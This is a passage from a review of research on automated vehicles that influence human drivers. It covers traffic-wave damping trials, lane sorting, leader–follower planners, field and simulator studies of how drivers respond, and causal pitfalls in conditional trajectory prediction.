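An automated vehicle can interrupt this growth by driving steadily at the average speed of the traffic. The gap in front of it widens when the car ahead speeds up and shrinks when that car slows down. In the example, if the speed of the car ahead varies by 2 m/s either side of the average, the gap changes by about 11 metres. A vehicle with that much room to spare doesn't have to brake, so the driver behind it follows a steady car, and the growth starts again from almost nothing.

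The vehicle has to drive slowly enough that it doesn't catch up with the car ahead and have to brake, but fast enough that it doesn't hold everyone up. But it needs much less information about people than a leader–follower planner does, because it relies only on the driver behind to follow it.

### The ring-road experiment

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested the idea with 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track, 260 metres round. The track had no junctions or lane changes, so any waves had to come from how people followed each other. One car could control its own speed while a person steered it. The researchers told the other drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to prioritise catching up when a gap opened, so that they would not smooth out the waves themselves.

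Waves appeared between 55 and 161 seconds after the start. The team then tried a different damping method in each of three runs. The table compares the period when waves began with the best period under control.

| What controlled the car's speed | Standard deviation of speed | Fuel per 100 km | Hard braking per vehicle per km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, at a speed set from outside | 3.31 → 0.64 m/s | 24.6 → 14.1 litres | 8.58 → 0.12 | +14.1% |
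| A trained human driver, at a speed set from outside | 2.36 → 1.19 m/s | 21.8 → 17.0 litres | 9.50 → 2.27 | +9.8% |
| Software that estimated the average speed itself | 3.85 → 1.74 m/s | 29.0 → 20.9 litres | 9.66 → 2.47 | −2.5% |

In the first run, damping worked best at 7.5 m/s, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic. When the researchers raised the speed to 8 m/s, a wave formed again, and when they returned it to 7.5 m/s, the wave faded. It came back after they switched the software off. This is good evidence that the one car caused the change.

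The size of the benefit is less certain. The team ran each method only once, and picking the best period makes all three look better. Drivers who hurry to close gaps probably also make stronger waves than ordinary drivers, which leaves more room for improvement. The software that worked without outside help is the closest to what a vehicle would need on a real road, and it only partly reversed the wave's effects on fuel use and traffic flow. Before the wave formed in that run, the cars used 17.7 litres per 100 km and passed at 2,160 an hour. With the software in control, they used 20.9 litres per 100 km and passed at 1,711 an hour.

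The run with the trained driver shows that a person can damp traffic waves too. In *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025), drivers who took a course in steadier following used less fuel and left larger gaps afterwards, with no significant change in average speed.

### A hundred vehicles on Interstate 24

The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities working with car makers and the Tennessee transport department, tested the method on an open road. Its experiment ran on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The consortium put 100 specially equipped vehicles into the morning rush hour, with people steering and software controlling the speed. The final project report, *CIRCLES*, estimates that these vehicles made up a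 little over 2% of the traffic around them.

A central computer set target speeds for each stretch of road. It combined commercial traffic data, which was about three minutes old, with reports that the vehicles sent every second. A learned controller on 97 of the vehicles then adjusted the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set gap behind the car ahead. The controller chose the maximum speed and one of three gaps: roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds.

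The researchers trained this controller by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation. Its reward at each moment was

$$r_t = 1 - c_1 a_t^2 - c_2\,(v_t - v_t^{\text{target}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_t^i - c_4\, g_t$$

where $a_t$ is the vehicle's acceleration, $v_t$ its speed, $E_t^i$ the fuel that vehicle $i$ is burning, and $g_t$ is 1 if the gap ahead is too short or too long and 0 otherwise. The constants $c_1$ to $c_4$ are weights. The fuel term averages over $n$ vehicles, so the controller scores better when the cars behind it save fuel, a benefit that a courtesy term would not reward.

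In training, the automated vehicle followed a recorded human drive from the same highway, and a line of simulated drivers followed it. Their behavior came from the intelligent driver model, with settings that made waves grow, and no one changed lanes. Rahmani and colleagues warn that such models reproduce overall traffic patterns but have difficulty capturing how individual drivers vary and adapt. According to *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026), this variation helps to steady traffic. If so, simulated traffic without it would give a controller more to fix than real traffic does.

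Simulated fuel savings therefore call for some caution. In *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025), three automated vehicles in a simulated line of 20 vehicles cut total fuel use by 24% when the line followed a recorded Interstate 24 driver. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Modeling Study Estimates Connected and Automated Vehicles Reduce Fuel Consumption* (2025) gives an estimate of up to 18%.

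### What happened behind one vehicle

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) provides the most precise measurement from the road, for a vehicle with a hand-designed controller. At every moment, the controller computed three accelerations and used the lowest. The first would keep the vehicle safe if the car ahead braked to a stop, the second would bring it to its target speed, and the third, based on a prediction of the car ahead's motion, would keep braking as gentle as possible. Along a 4.2-mile stretch of road, 276 roadside cameras recorded the path of every car.

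As one wave passed, the variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the vehicle in its lane. Among cars up to 400 metres behind, it was 9.4, or 52% lower. The effect faded further back:

| Cars behind, up to | 200 m | 400 m | 600 m | 800 m | 1,000 m | 1,200 m | 1,400 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance compared with cars up to 1,400 m ahead | −58% | −52% | −52% | −41% | −22% | −11% | +5% |

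Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the vehicle, as the car-following law predicts when human drivers start amplifying small disturbances again. The result comes from one wave in one lane on one morning, so it shows that a single vehicle can damp a wave in real traffic, but not how often one would do so.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) discusses the benefits of smoothing traffic with learned controllers, both in simulation and on the road. Caltrans, California's transport department, reported that initial tests showed fewer phantom jams, before the researchers had finished reviewing the data.

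### Why an open road is harder

The researchers could switch the controller on and off on the ring and watch the same drivers respond. The fleet's effect is harder to measure on Interstate 24, because the cars around each vehicle keep changing, traffic waves arrive from bottlenecks far ahead, and nobody can repeat the same morning without the fleet for comparison.

Hayat and colleagues couldn't observe the same traffic without the automated vehicle, so they compared cars behind it with cars ahead of it, and its lane with one that had no automated vehicle. They skipped the adjacent lane because the vehicle might have affected that too. Still, cars ahead and behind meet a traffic wave at different places and times, so their speeds could differ somewhat even without the vehicle. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, published in 2025, describes a traffic simulation for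 evaluating the whole experiment. A simulation can estimate what traffic would have been like that morning without the fleet, but the estimate depends on how its simulated drivers behave.

Comparing different days is no easier. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimated how much of this corridor's congestion the best possible speed control could remove. Over eight congested mornings, the estimates ranged from 17% to 89%, or between half a minute and two minutes per vehicle over 5.6 kilometres. With that much natural variation, a difference between a test week and an ordinary week could easily be unrelated to the fleet.

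*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more data to describe the waves themselves, drawing on nine weeks of weekday mornings in 2024 and more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories. It estimates how much smoothing could reduce emissions but does not measure reductions achieved by a fleet.

### Moving drivers into better lanes

Wave damping leaves the cars in the order it finds them. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, want automated vehicles to rearrange them. In their model an automated vehicle can follow another automated vehicle at a short distance $\bar h$, and every other pair needs a longer distance $h$. If a share $\beta$ of the cars in a lane are automated and their order is random, a car of length $L$ takes up on average

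$$L + h - \beta^2 (h - \bar h)$$

metres of road. The share is squared because a short gap needs two automated vehicles in a row. If all the automated vehicles in the lane drive together, $\beta^2$ becomes $\beta$ and the cars take up less room.

Suppose that cars are 5 metres long, the two distances are 5 and 25 metres, and half the cars on a three-lane road are automated. A kilometre of road then holds 120 cars if the automated ones are scattered at random through every lane. It holds about 145 if automated and human-driven cars are sorted into lanes as well as possible, and 150 if the automated cars in each lane are also grouped together. Lazar and colleagues prove that the best sorting leaves at most one mixed lane, and that reordering the cars within sorted lanes can add at most 20% on a three-lane road. Most of the gain therefore usually comes from sorting.

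Lazar and colleagues use the leader–follower planner from 2016 to rearrange human drivers on the road. Each automated vehicle influences one driver, for instance by slowing down in front of her until she loses patience and changes lanes. They demonstrated this only in simulation.

This is harder to defend than wave damping. It depends on predicting individual drivers, and it slows some drivers immediately for a gain that mostly goes to others. It also needs many automated vehicles, because if they made up only 2% of traffic, perfect ordering in the example would raise capacity by only about 1%.

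Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Green Choice* that extra capacity can increase the average delay when drivers all choose the route that is quickest for themselves. They propose influencing people through prices instead, with a ride service that charges less for slower routes. Passengers can see that offer and turn it down, but a driver cannot refuse to be held up by a deliberately slow vehicle.

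### Cut-ins, small fleets and lost time

A vehicle that absorbs a wave has to let the gap ahead of it grow, and other drivers may move into that gap. The 11-metre swing in the earlier example is enough room for a car. Each cut-in uses up space the vehicle needs, and lane changes can start new waves. Stern and colleagues call this the central challenge on roads with several lanes. On Interstate 24, a close cut-in could switch off the controller that Hayat and colleagues tested, and the driver then had to restore the gap by hand.

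Supporters can reply that the gap is large only while there is a wave to absorb. In the first ring run, it shrank once the traffic was smooth. The learned controller was also penalized in training for long gaps, and it could not set the cruise control more than 15 mph below the vehicle's recent speed. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) suggests that drivers are less likely to overtake a vehicle whose controller also responds to the cars behind it, but its analysis covers a single lane and leaves overtaking to later work. The best answer so far comes from Interstate 24, where the vehicle damped a wave in four lanes of ordinary traffic with drivers free to cut in.

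The benefit also depends on how many automated vehicles take part. If the fronts of successive cars in a lane are 25 metres apart and 2% of the cars are participating automated vehicles, there is one every 1,250 metres on average. Smoothing that lasts for 600 metres then reaches about half the cars. A share of about 4% would reach nearly all of them if the automated vehicles were evenly spaced, which they may not be. Supporters regard it as a major advantage that the method could work with such a small share, long before most cars are automated.

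The drivers behind these automated vehicles never agreed to be influenced. Supporters can reply that these drivers brake less and save fuel, and that automated vehicles affect traffic even if their software is left unchanged. The CIRCLES report notes that studies have found negative effects from ordinary adaptive cruise control. A road authority could also influence traffic more openly, by changing speed limits. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a learned system that does this on the same corridor, where every driver is subject to the same limit. Stern and colleagues argue, however, that fixed equipment has little effect on waves that form between the points where it acts.

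The passenger in the automated vehicle may lose time as well. On the ring, where nobody could overtake, the average speed of all the cars rose from about 6.3 to 7.2 m/s in the first run. On a highway, other cars can cut in, and each one sets the vehicle back by roughly two seconds, the gap between one car and the next, so ten cut-ins delay it by about 20 seconds. The loss can be small. The vehicle that Hayat and colleagues followed drove steadily through the wave and still caught up with the slow traffic ahead, so driving faster would have saved it little time.

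Even so, the passenger bears any delay alone, while most of the people who benefit are in the cars behind. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay for this kind of driving, and manufacturers that compete on journey time have little reason to offer it. *Ego2Flow* (2026) is a benchmark that scores automated driving by its effect on the whole traffic system, including completed trips, hard braking and energy use. A regulator or a city could at least use it to reward manufacturers whose cars improve traffic for others.

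## Do people respond as predicted, and do they go on doing so?

Every approach except keeping clear depends on predicting how people will react to the vehicle's movements. Even damping traffic waves depends on the driver behind following the vehicle. In the founding studies of 2016, a few people in a simulator reacted to pushes and probes roughly as intended. Later experiments have tested more people, and some lasted long enough for participants to learn what the vehicle would do.

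### Responding, always yielding and never yielding

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, compared three ways for an automated vehicle to behave at a junction. Fifty New York drivers in virtual-reality headsets each drove through 12 junctions with yield signs on both approaches. The automated vehicle matched the driver's speed on the way in, so that both arrived at about the same time. One version then drove straight through. Another always slowed and crept up to the junction before crossing. The third responded to the human driver, using a neural network trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers to decide when to go.

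Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed the driving data from this experiment. Their counts show how often the human went first:

| Automated vehicle | Human had right of way | Vehicle had right of way | Right of way unclear | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 4 of 74 | 3 of 71 | 3 of 50 | 5% |
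| Responds | 52 of 75 | 34 of 75 | 30 of 50 | 58% |
| Always yields | 61 of 75 | 54 of 75 | 36 of 49 | 76% |

A leader–follower planner would predict that everyone gives way to a vehicle that clearly won't yield, and 95% of drivers did. Having the right of way made little difference. The same planner would predict that nobody gives way to a vehicle that yields, but people let it go first in 24% of trials. Both figures are close to the 95% and 20% assumed earlier for the merge game. The 5% who didn't give way are far too many for a planner to treat yielding as certain, though 5% is not a crash rate, because some of those ten people may have arrived before the never-yielding vehicle.

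After each junction, the drivers rated their stress and relaxation on five-point scales. With the responsive vehicle, they were less stressed than with the vehicle that always yielded (by 0.49 points) or the one that never yielded (by 0.78), and more relaxed (by 0.55 and 0.90 points, respectively). The vehicle's behaviour accounted for 15% of the variation in stress and 18% in relaxation, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the statistical model. The layout of the junction accounted for under 2%.

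The ratings for hesitation differed, with people hesitating most with the vehicle that always yielded and about equally little with the other two. Of the 12 who commented on the yielding vehicle, several could not tell whether it would wait or roll through. One recalled standoffs with Waymo cars in San Francisco that lasted up to 30 seconds. Twenty people found the never-yielding vehicle aggressive and 15 found it reckless, though a few liked knowing at once that they should wait.

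These results are good evidence against both extremes, with two reservations. The yielding vehicle never came to a clear stop, so its yielding was ambiguous, and a vehicle that stopped well short of the junction might have done better. The responsive vehicle also drove more like a person than the others, and participants rated it more familiar (8.3 out of 10, against 7.4 and 7.3), so its responsiveness and its familiarity may each have contributed to its results. Yang and colleagues did not test a planner that leads, which is less crude than a vehicle that never yields because it backs off when it predicts a collision.

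Broaddus and colleagues also fitted a formula for the driver's use of the pedals, $u_H$, which runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration:

$$u_H[t] = w_H^\top \mathbf{x}_H[t] + w_R^\top \mathbf{x}_R[t] + b$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_H$ and $\mathbf{x}_R$ are the two cars' positions over a three-second window that ends half a second earlier, to allow for reaction time. The formula does not assume that the driver chooses her best response. The paper reports that its mean squared error stayed below 1 in all 31 groups of trials, but this is a weak test, since the error would also never exceed 1 if the formula always predicted no pedal use. The fitted formulas are more useful for describing how drivers behaved. When right of way was unclear and the yielding vehicle went first, drivers typically accelerated early, then braked and waited, then accelerated again.

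People also differ in ways that averages don't show. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), participants who found automated vehicles reckless split almost evenly between those who overtook to get away from them and those who kept a larger distance or waited for the vehicle to act first. A planner built on the assumption that drivers make room when pushed would correctly predict only the second group's response.

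### The game-of-chicken argument

At a crossing without lights, pedestrians usually wait for cars even when the law gives them priority, because a driver might be drunk or not looking and the pedestrian has far more to lose. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, treats this as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both want to avoid a collision. An automated vehicle removes the risk of a drunk or distracted driver. If pedestrians know that the vehicle will always stop, they no longer have a reason to wait, and the vehicle makes slow progress.

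In the merge game, a little doubt is enough to make people yield. As before, the driver holds only if she thinks the chance that the vehicle will go is below one in eight, or below about one in 670 if the crash payoff is −2,000. Human drivers are unreliable enough to create that much doubt, but if a vehicle is known to wait every time, she no longer has that reason to yield.

The argument holds only under certain conditions. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball says that pedestrians can cross safely only if the vehicle has enough distance to brake. A vehicle travelling at 14 m/s needs about 12 metres to stop even when it brakes at 8 m/s², so nobody can safely step out 10 metres ahead of it. People must also be able to tell which cars are automated, as The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out. Drivers may change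 their behaviour less than pedestrians, because they are better protected and so already contest gaps with one another.

### Do drivers take advantage?

In some surveys, people say they would drive more aggressively around automated vehicles. Liu (2022), in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, describes a survey of 495 people in China and 503 in South Korea about 11 aggressive manoeuvres, such as overtaking on the wrong side. People who imagined an automated vehicle rated themselves more likely to do these things than people who imagined a human driver. But when Liu and a colleague asked about courtesy and patience instead, the type of vehicle made no difference. A video-based survey by Ma and Zhang, *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, found greater aggression towards automated vehicles only among people whose driving style was already aggressive or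 moderate. Pedestrians surveyed for *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025) said they would be more careful around automated vehicles in all but one of the situations described to them.

Experiments that measure driving also disagree, possibly because researchers told participants different things beforehand. *In the driver's mind* (2024) reports that drivers overtook the same way whether or not the oncoming car was automated. It notes that in the earlier experiments where people accepted shorter gaps, researchers had told them how the automated vehicle would behave, while experiments where people were told nothing found no significant difference. One of the earlier experiments was a Dutch field test by Soni and colleagues, in which a person secretly drove the supposedly automated car. According to *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed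 Traffic* (2025), 18 drivers in that test accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter distances, but their car-following did not differ significantly. In another field test that the paper describes, people followed an automated vehicle differently only if they could see that it was automated.

Unni, Trende and colleagues tested this expectation under time pressure in *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (2022). Twelve German drivers aged 21 to 29 each made 100 left turns across oncoming traffic in a simulator, and earned a euro for every ten turns they finished in time without driving riskily. About 15% of the oncoming cars were yellow and had no visible driver. The researchers told the drivers that these cars were automated, braked faster and avoided risk, but the cars actually drove exactly like the others.

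Drivers accepted a gap of about 3.1 seconds half the time, whether it was in front of an automated car (3.09 seconds) or a human-driven one (3.08 seconds). But they chose more consistently in front of automated cars. Acceptance rose from 5% to 95% as the gap grew by 0.65 seconds for automated cars, compared with 4.17 seconds for human-driven ones. According to the fitted curves, drivers would take a 2.5-second gap 31% of the time in front of a human-driven car and less than 1% of the time in front of an automated one. At 3.5 seconds, they would take it 64% of the time in front of a human-driven car and 98% in front of an automated one. Unni and colleagues interpret the steeper curve as greater certainty about what the automated car would do. But the experiment included few gaps between 3 and 6 seconds and few automated cars, so the curves are uncertain where they differ.

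Seven of the 12 drivers said they preferred to turn in front of automated cars. Blood oxygen in their brains, measured by a cap that uses near-infrared light, also differed between the two kinds of car. Using four seconds of readings around each turn, software correctly identified the kind of car 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The differences were clearest in areas at the front of the brain associated with weighing up actions. Since the automated cars were also rarer, yellow and apparently empty, some of the difference may come from how they looked rather than from what drivers expected of them.

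*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cars that cut in ahead of a Waymo vehicle on real roads with 3,172 that cut in ahead of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo vehicle and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven cars. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it remained when the researchers compared only cars at similar speeds. As in the German simulator, the most extreme choices were rarer with automated vehicles. In front of them, 9.1% of gaps were under 5 metres, against 14.4% for human-driven cars, and 58.9% were between 5 and 10 metres, against 37.4%.

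Alhuraish and colleagues think drivers may be exploiting the vehicle's caution, or may just have learned that it brakes smoothly. Their data can't show which, and the speed of the cars that cut in could also explain their behaviour without exploitation. Cars that cut in front of the Waymo vehicle were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it, while those that cut in front of human-driven vehicles were typically 3.8 km/h faster. The researchers count the larger difference as a sign of exploitation, but a driver pulling away from the car behind needs less room. The Waymo vehicle also kept a longer gap ahead, which may have attracted drivers who would not have cut in elsewhere. Adding another 2 metres of margin, as the researchers recommend, might attract more of them.

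People also tend to follow automated vehicles more closely. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) lists several studies that found this, including a test in which drivers felt more comfortable behind Texas A&M University's automated Chevy Bolt. This may be a reasonable response to a smoother car. A leader–follower planner would still have to account for it, because a driver who follows more closely needs more warning before the vehicle ahead slows.

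### Punishing drivers who push in

If constant yielding invites people to push in, the vehicle could sometimes refuse. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, look for a refusal that costs the vehicle as little as possible. In outline, the planner solves

$$\max_{\pi_R} V_R\big(\pi_R, M(\pi_R)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_H\big(\pi_R, M(\pi_R)\big) \le \theta,$$

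where $\pi_R$ is the vehicle's policy, $M(\pi_R)$ is the person's best response to it, and $V_R$ and $V_H$ are their payoffs. Without the constraint, this is ordinary leader–follower planning. The cap $\theta$ limits what the person can earn in the punishing round, and the vehicle does as well as it can under that cap. It never has to threaten a crash, because it can punish by being slow.

Cooper and colleagues tested the method on people in an online game. The participant's car and the automated vehicle approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. The automated vehicle backed off if a participant forced it to. With one group, it did nothing further. With the other, it took the bridge in the next round and blocked it for 18 seconds while honking, which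 left the participant with about 2 cents.

About 15% of people in each group never pushed in. Of those who did, all 16 in the unpunished group did it again. In the punished group, 14 of 31 stopped after the first time ($p = 0.0016$), and most of the group gave up after a few rounds. In the unpunished group, 32% thought their own driving had been fair, compared with 73% of the punished group.

The experiment shows that people will push in when they profit from it, and that punishing them makes them do it less. Punishment is harder to apply on a road, where the driver may never meet the same vehicle again. In the simplified game that the researchers used to compute the policy, a person gains about 2 cents by pushing in and loses at least 8 if she is punished. If the chance of meeting the vehicle again and being punished is well below a quarter, she still gains on average by pushing in. A fleet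 could recognise drivers by their number plates, but blocking a real bridge would also punish everyone queuing behind. The honking may also have helped to reduce pushing in, since the researchers found in earlier trials that people didn't understand the punishment without it.

### Influence that fades

Drivers can also learn to resist a vehicle that leads. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people meet the same leader–follower planner 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at a junction and at a roundabout. The more the planner slowed them down, the higher its reward. Forty-five people watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass, and another ten drove a simulator with a wheel and pedals.

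Between the first encounter and the last, online participants became more likely to pass on the highway and at the junction. At the roundabout, they rarely yielded even at first. The ten drivers got further along the road in all three settings, by about 1.1 standard deviations of the change on average. All the drivers had practised until they scored like experts, so better car control probably explains little of this. They had learned what the vehicle would do and how to get round it. The planner kept predicting that they would slow down because it treats every encounter as the first.

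The 2022 remedy is to make the vehicle harder to predict. The planner gets a bonus for increasing the person's uncertainty about whether it will move out of her way:

$$R_R + \lambda H(b_H)$$

Here $b_H$ is what she believes about the vehicle and, as in the 2016 probing planner, $H$ is entropy. The unpredictable planner slowed simulated drivers more than the ordinary leader–follower planner did. The test on people used a drone instead of a car. Eleven people crossed a room 25 times with each planner while the drone crossed their path. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away from them.

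Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, have the planner model the learning itself:

$$z_{t+1} = g_s(s_t, a_R, a_H, z_t, \phi_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = g_l(s_t, a_R, a_H, \phi_t)$$

The hidden variable $z$ is the driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and $\phi$ describes how the driver changes strategy in response to the vehicle. Both can change with each encounter. The planner keeps estimates of both and chooses actions $a_R$ for their effects on both the current encounter and later ones. If it predicts that a third push will make the driver start racing the vehicle, it can avoid that push.

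The researchers tested this planner on 20 people, 16 of them men. Each drove 180 simulated encounters, divided equally between this planner, the leader–follower planner and a version of it with random variation added. The new planner held people back more than either of the others on the highway and at a junction, and it still crossed the junction ahead of them after 30 encounters. It also had fewer collisions at the junction. Participants found it harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more.

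In Yang and colleagues' study, drivers hesitated most when they couldn't tell what the vehicle would do, and a driver who can't predict a vehicle may brake hard or swerve. In Sagheb's experiments, drivers lost only points for a collision. The vehicle's goal was also to hold them back, which gave them good reason to look for a way round it. Drivers might adapt less to a vehicle that gets them to slow down for two seconds on a ramp, but none of these experiments tested that.

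### Weeks, months and other places

None of these experiments followed the same drivers for weeks. People probably learn faster from dozens of encounters in quick succession, with a score on the screen, than from occasional encounters on the way to work. But commuters in a city with a large fleet may meet hundreds of automated vehicles in a year and hear about them from others. Some drivers in the Waymo recordings may have had that experience, but the data don't identify individual drivers, so they can't be used to tell whether anyone's behaviour changed. The experiments do show that people can change quickly, so a planner needs to keep re-estimating how often they yield.

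The evidence on differences between places is even weaker. Liu's survey used the same questions in China and South Korea, but it measured intentions rather than behaviour. People in China with a better opinion of automated vehicles were slightly less inclined to bully them ($r = -0.165$), while the link was not significant in South Korea. The Dutch, German and American driving studies used different tasks, so their results can't be compared country by country.

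Yang and colleagues' interviews suggest that local custom matters a good deal. When asked what decides who should yield, 46 of the 50 New Yorkers mentioned who arrived first, and only four mentioned the legal rule that drivers who arrive together yield to the car on the right. Most thought that a car going straight had priority over one turning left, whichever side it came from. The researchers expect their responsive vehicle to do less well among drivers who behave differently from the people its network learned from. A company that moves its vehicles to a new city should therefore measure how often drivers there make room, rather than let the planner rely on the old figure.

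## Do learned predictors and policies count on too much cooperation?

A planner can estimate from recorded traffic how often drivers make room. A policy, a learned rule for choosing the vehicle's next action, can instead learn this by trial and error among simulated drivers. Either method may overestimate how much real drivers will cooperate.

### Merges that somebody had already made possible

Conditional prediction means forecasting other drivers separately for each motion the vehicle might choose. Waymo researchers published an early description of it in 2021. Their network takes one possible path for the vehicle and returns the likely paths of the cars around it. During training, the network receives the path that the recorded vehicle took and learns to predict everyone else's. The planner can then compare predictions of what the driver behind a gap will do if the vehicle merges and if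 it waits.

The difficulty is that people in recordings chose when to merge, and they mostly merged where somebody had already made room. Suppose half of all drivers open a gap, and recorded cars merge in front of 90% of those drivers and 10% of the rest. Out of 100 encounters, 45 are merges in front of a driver who opened a gap and 5 are merges in front of one who didn't, so

$$P(\text{yields} \mid \text{merge}) = \frac{45}{45+5} = 0.9.$$

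That is above the merge game's threshold of 0.875, and it puts the value of going at $23(0.9) - 20 = 0.7$. But merging doesn't cause anyone to yield in this example. A planner that merged at random would find an open gap only half the time, so going would be worth $23(0.5) - 20 = -8.5$.

If the planner also conditions its forecast for waiting, the estimated value of waiting is 0.9, because recorded cars mostly waited beside drivers who did not open a gap. The vehicle then waits, by a narrow margin. But the recordings become more misleading as the recorded drivers get better at choosing when to merge. If they merged in front of 95% of those who opened a gap and 5% of the rest, the estimated values are 1.85 for going and 0.95 for waiting, so the vehicle goes, even though the true value of going is still −8.5.

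The problem arises in forecasts that run several seconds ahead, since a planner could check directly whether the gap is open now. In the recordings, a driver slows at two seconds and the other car merges at four. Given a plan to merge at four seconds, the network therefore predicts that the driver will slow at two, before the automated vehicle has done anything to make her slow.

### Seeing and doing

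Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, explain the mistake with a distinction from the theory of causation. A conditional forecast, $p(x_H \mid x_R)$, describes what human drivers did in the cases where the other car took the path $x_R$. A planner needs the interventional forecast, $p(x_H \mid do(x_R))$, which describes what she would do if the vehicle took that path regardless of her behaviour. In that forecast, each step of her motion can depend only on what has already happened:

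$$p(x_H \mid do(x_R)) = \prod_t p(x_{H,t+1} \mid x_{H,\le t},\, x_{R,\le t})$$

The researchers simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 m/s and the automated one at 5 m/s. Whichever car would arrive sooner had priority, so the human driver would normally go first. The automated car then accelerated at 5 m/s², a hard acceleration, until it reached 10 m/s. In the conditional forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the researchers simulated the manoeuvre itself, she sometimes didn't yield, and when she did, she began braking much later than in the forecast. Under the priority rule, the automated car would accelerate like that only if she had already slowed, so a forecast conditioned on that acceleration already includes her slowing.

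The researchers then tested Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, on real recordings. They divided the vehicle's six-second plan into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of other road users' movements over the first two seconds. The later parts should add nothing, since nobody can react to a movement that hasn't happened yet, but each improved the forecast about a third as much as the first part did. When the researchers blocked the connection that fed the whole plan into the forecast, the later parts' contribution fell to about zero.

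Accuracy scores do not reveal this fault and may favour predictors that have it. On a measure of how much probability each predictor assigned to the real paths, the faulty version scored 13.4% better than a predictor that was not given the plan, while the corrected version scored only 4.8% better. The fault's average effect was small, with each later part of the plan shifting the predicted position by about a centimetre. But most recorded driving involves little interaction, and a planner would rely on the forecast most in the few scenes that involve more.

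Putting events in the right order doesn't remove every false inference. Suppose people in the recordings merged when another driver waved them in, but the recordings don't show the wave. Merging and yielding would still be correlated in the data, so even a model that uses no future information could wrongly infer that merging causes others to yield. Tang and colleagues call correct ordering only the basic requirement. A planner may also request forecasts for movements that nobody in the recordings made, and they suggest a separate check to detect such plans before the planner can exploit a bad forecast.

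### Asking a traffic model about each move

The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, from August 2026, gets its forecasts from SMART, a generative model trained to continue recorded traffic scenes one short step at a time. The planner makes many random variations of its current plan and groups similar ones. For each group, SMART generates several possible futures in which the other cars' next steps depend on what the vehicle has done so far, as an interventional forecast requires. The planner weights each future by its probability, adds up a penalty $S$ that includes the risk of collision, and blends the plans with weights proportional to $e^{-S/\beta}$. Plans with lower penalties therefore count more, and a smaller constant $\beta$ strengthens this preference.

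The researchers compared it with four simpler planners that used the same traffic model, running each 20 times on an on-ramp and 20 times in a left turn across traffic.

| Planner | Collisions on the ramp | Time to merge | Collisions in the left turn | Deadlocks in the left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0% | 8.3 s | 0% | 5% |
| Predict-then-plan | 10% | 11.5 s | 5% | 15% |
| Reactions to its previous plan only | 25% | 7.8 s | 5% | 10% |
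| One most likely reaction to each plan | 20% | 7.5 s | 10% | 20% |
| Several reactions, with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s | 10% | 30% |

On the ramp, all three simpler conditional planners crashed more often than the one that didn't account for its own influence. The paper attributes this to overestimating how cooperative the other driver was. Two of the three forecast reactions to every candidate plan step by step, so correct ordering alone wasn't enough to prevent the additional crashes. The planner that keeps only the most likely reaction has the same weakness as the leader–follower planner because it assumes that a driver who will probably yield is certain to yield.

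Twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%. The human drivers were also simulated, using a version of the intelligent driver model with varying willingness to cooperate. The researchers built the rival planners themselves.

Conditioning forecasts on the vehicle's plan also doesn't help in every scenario. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) predicts how traffic will react to each of five rough manoeuvres, then refines each manoeuvre using its forecast. In simulated lane changes, replacing these forecasts with ones that ignored the vehicle's plan lowered the score by 4.36 points out of 100. On a general set of hard scenarios, the same change made almost no difference.

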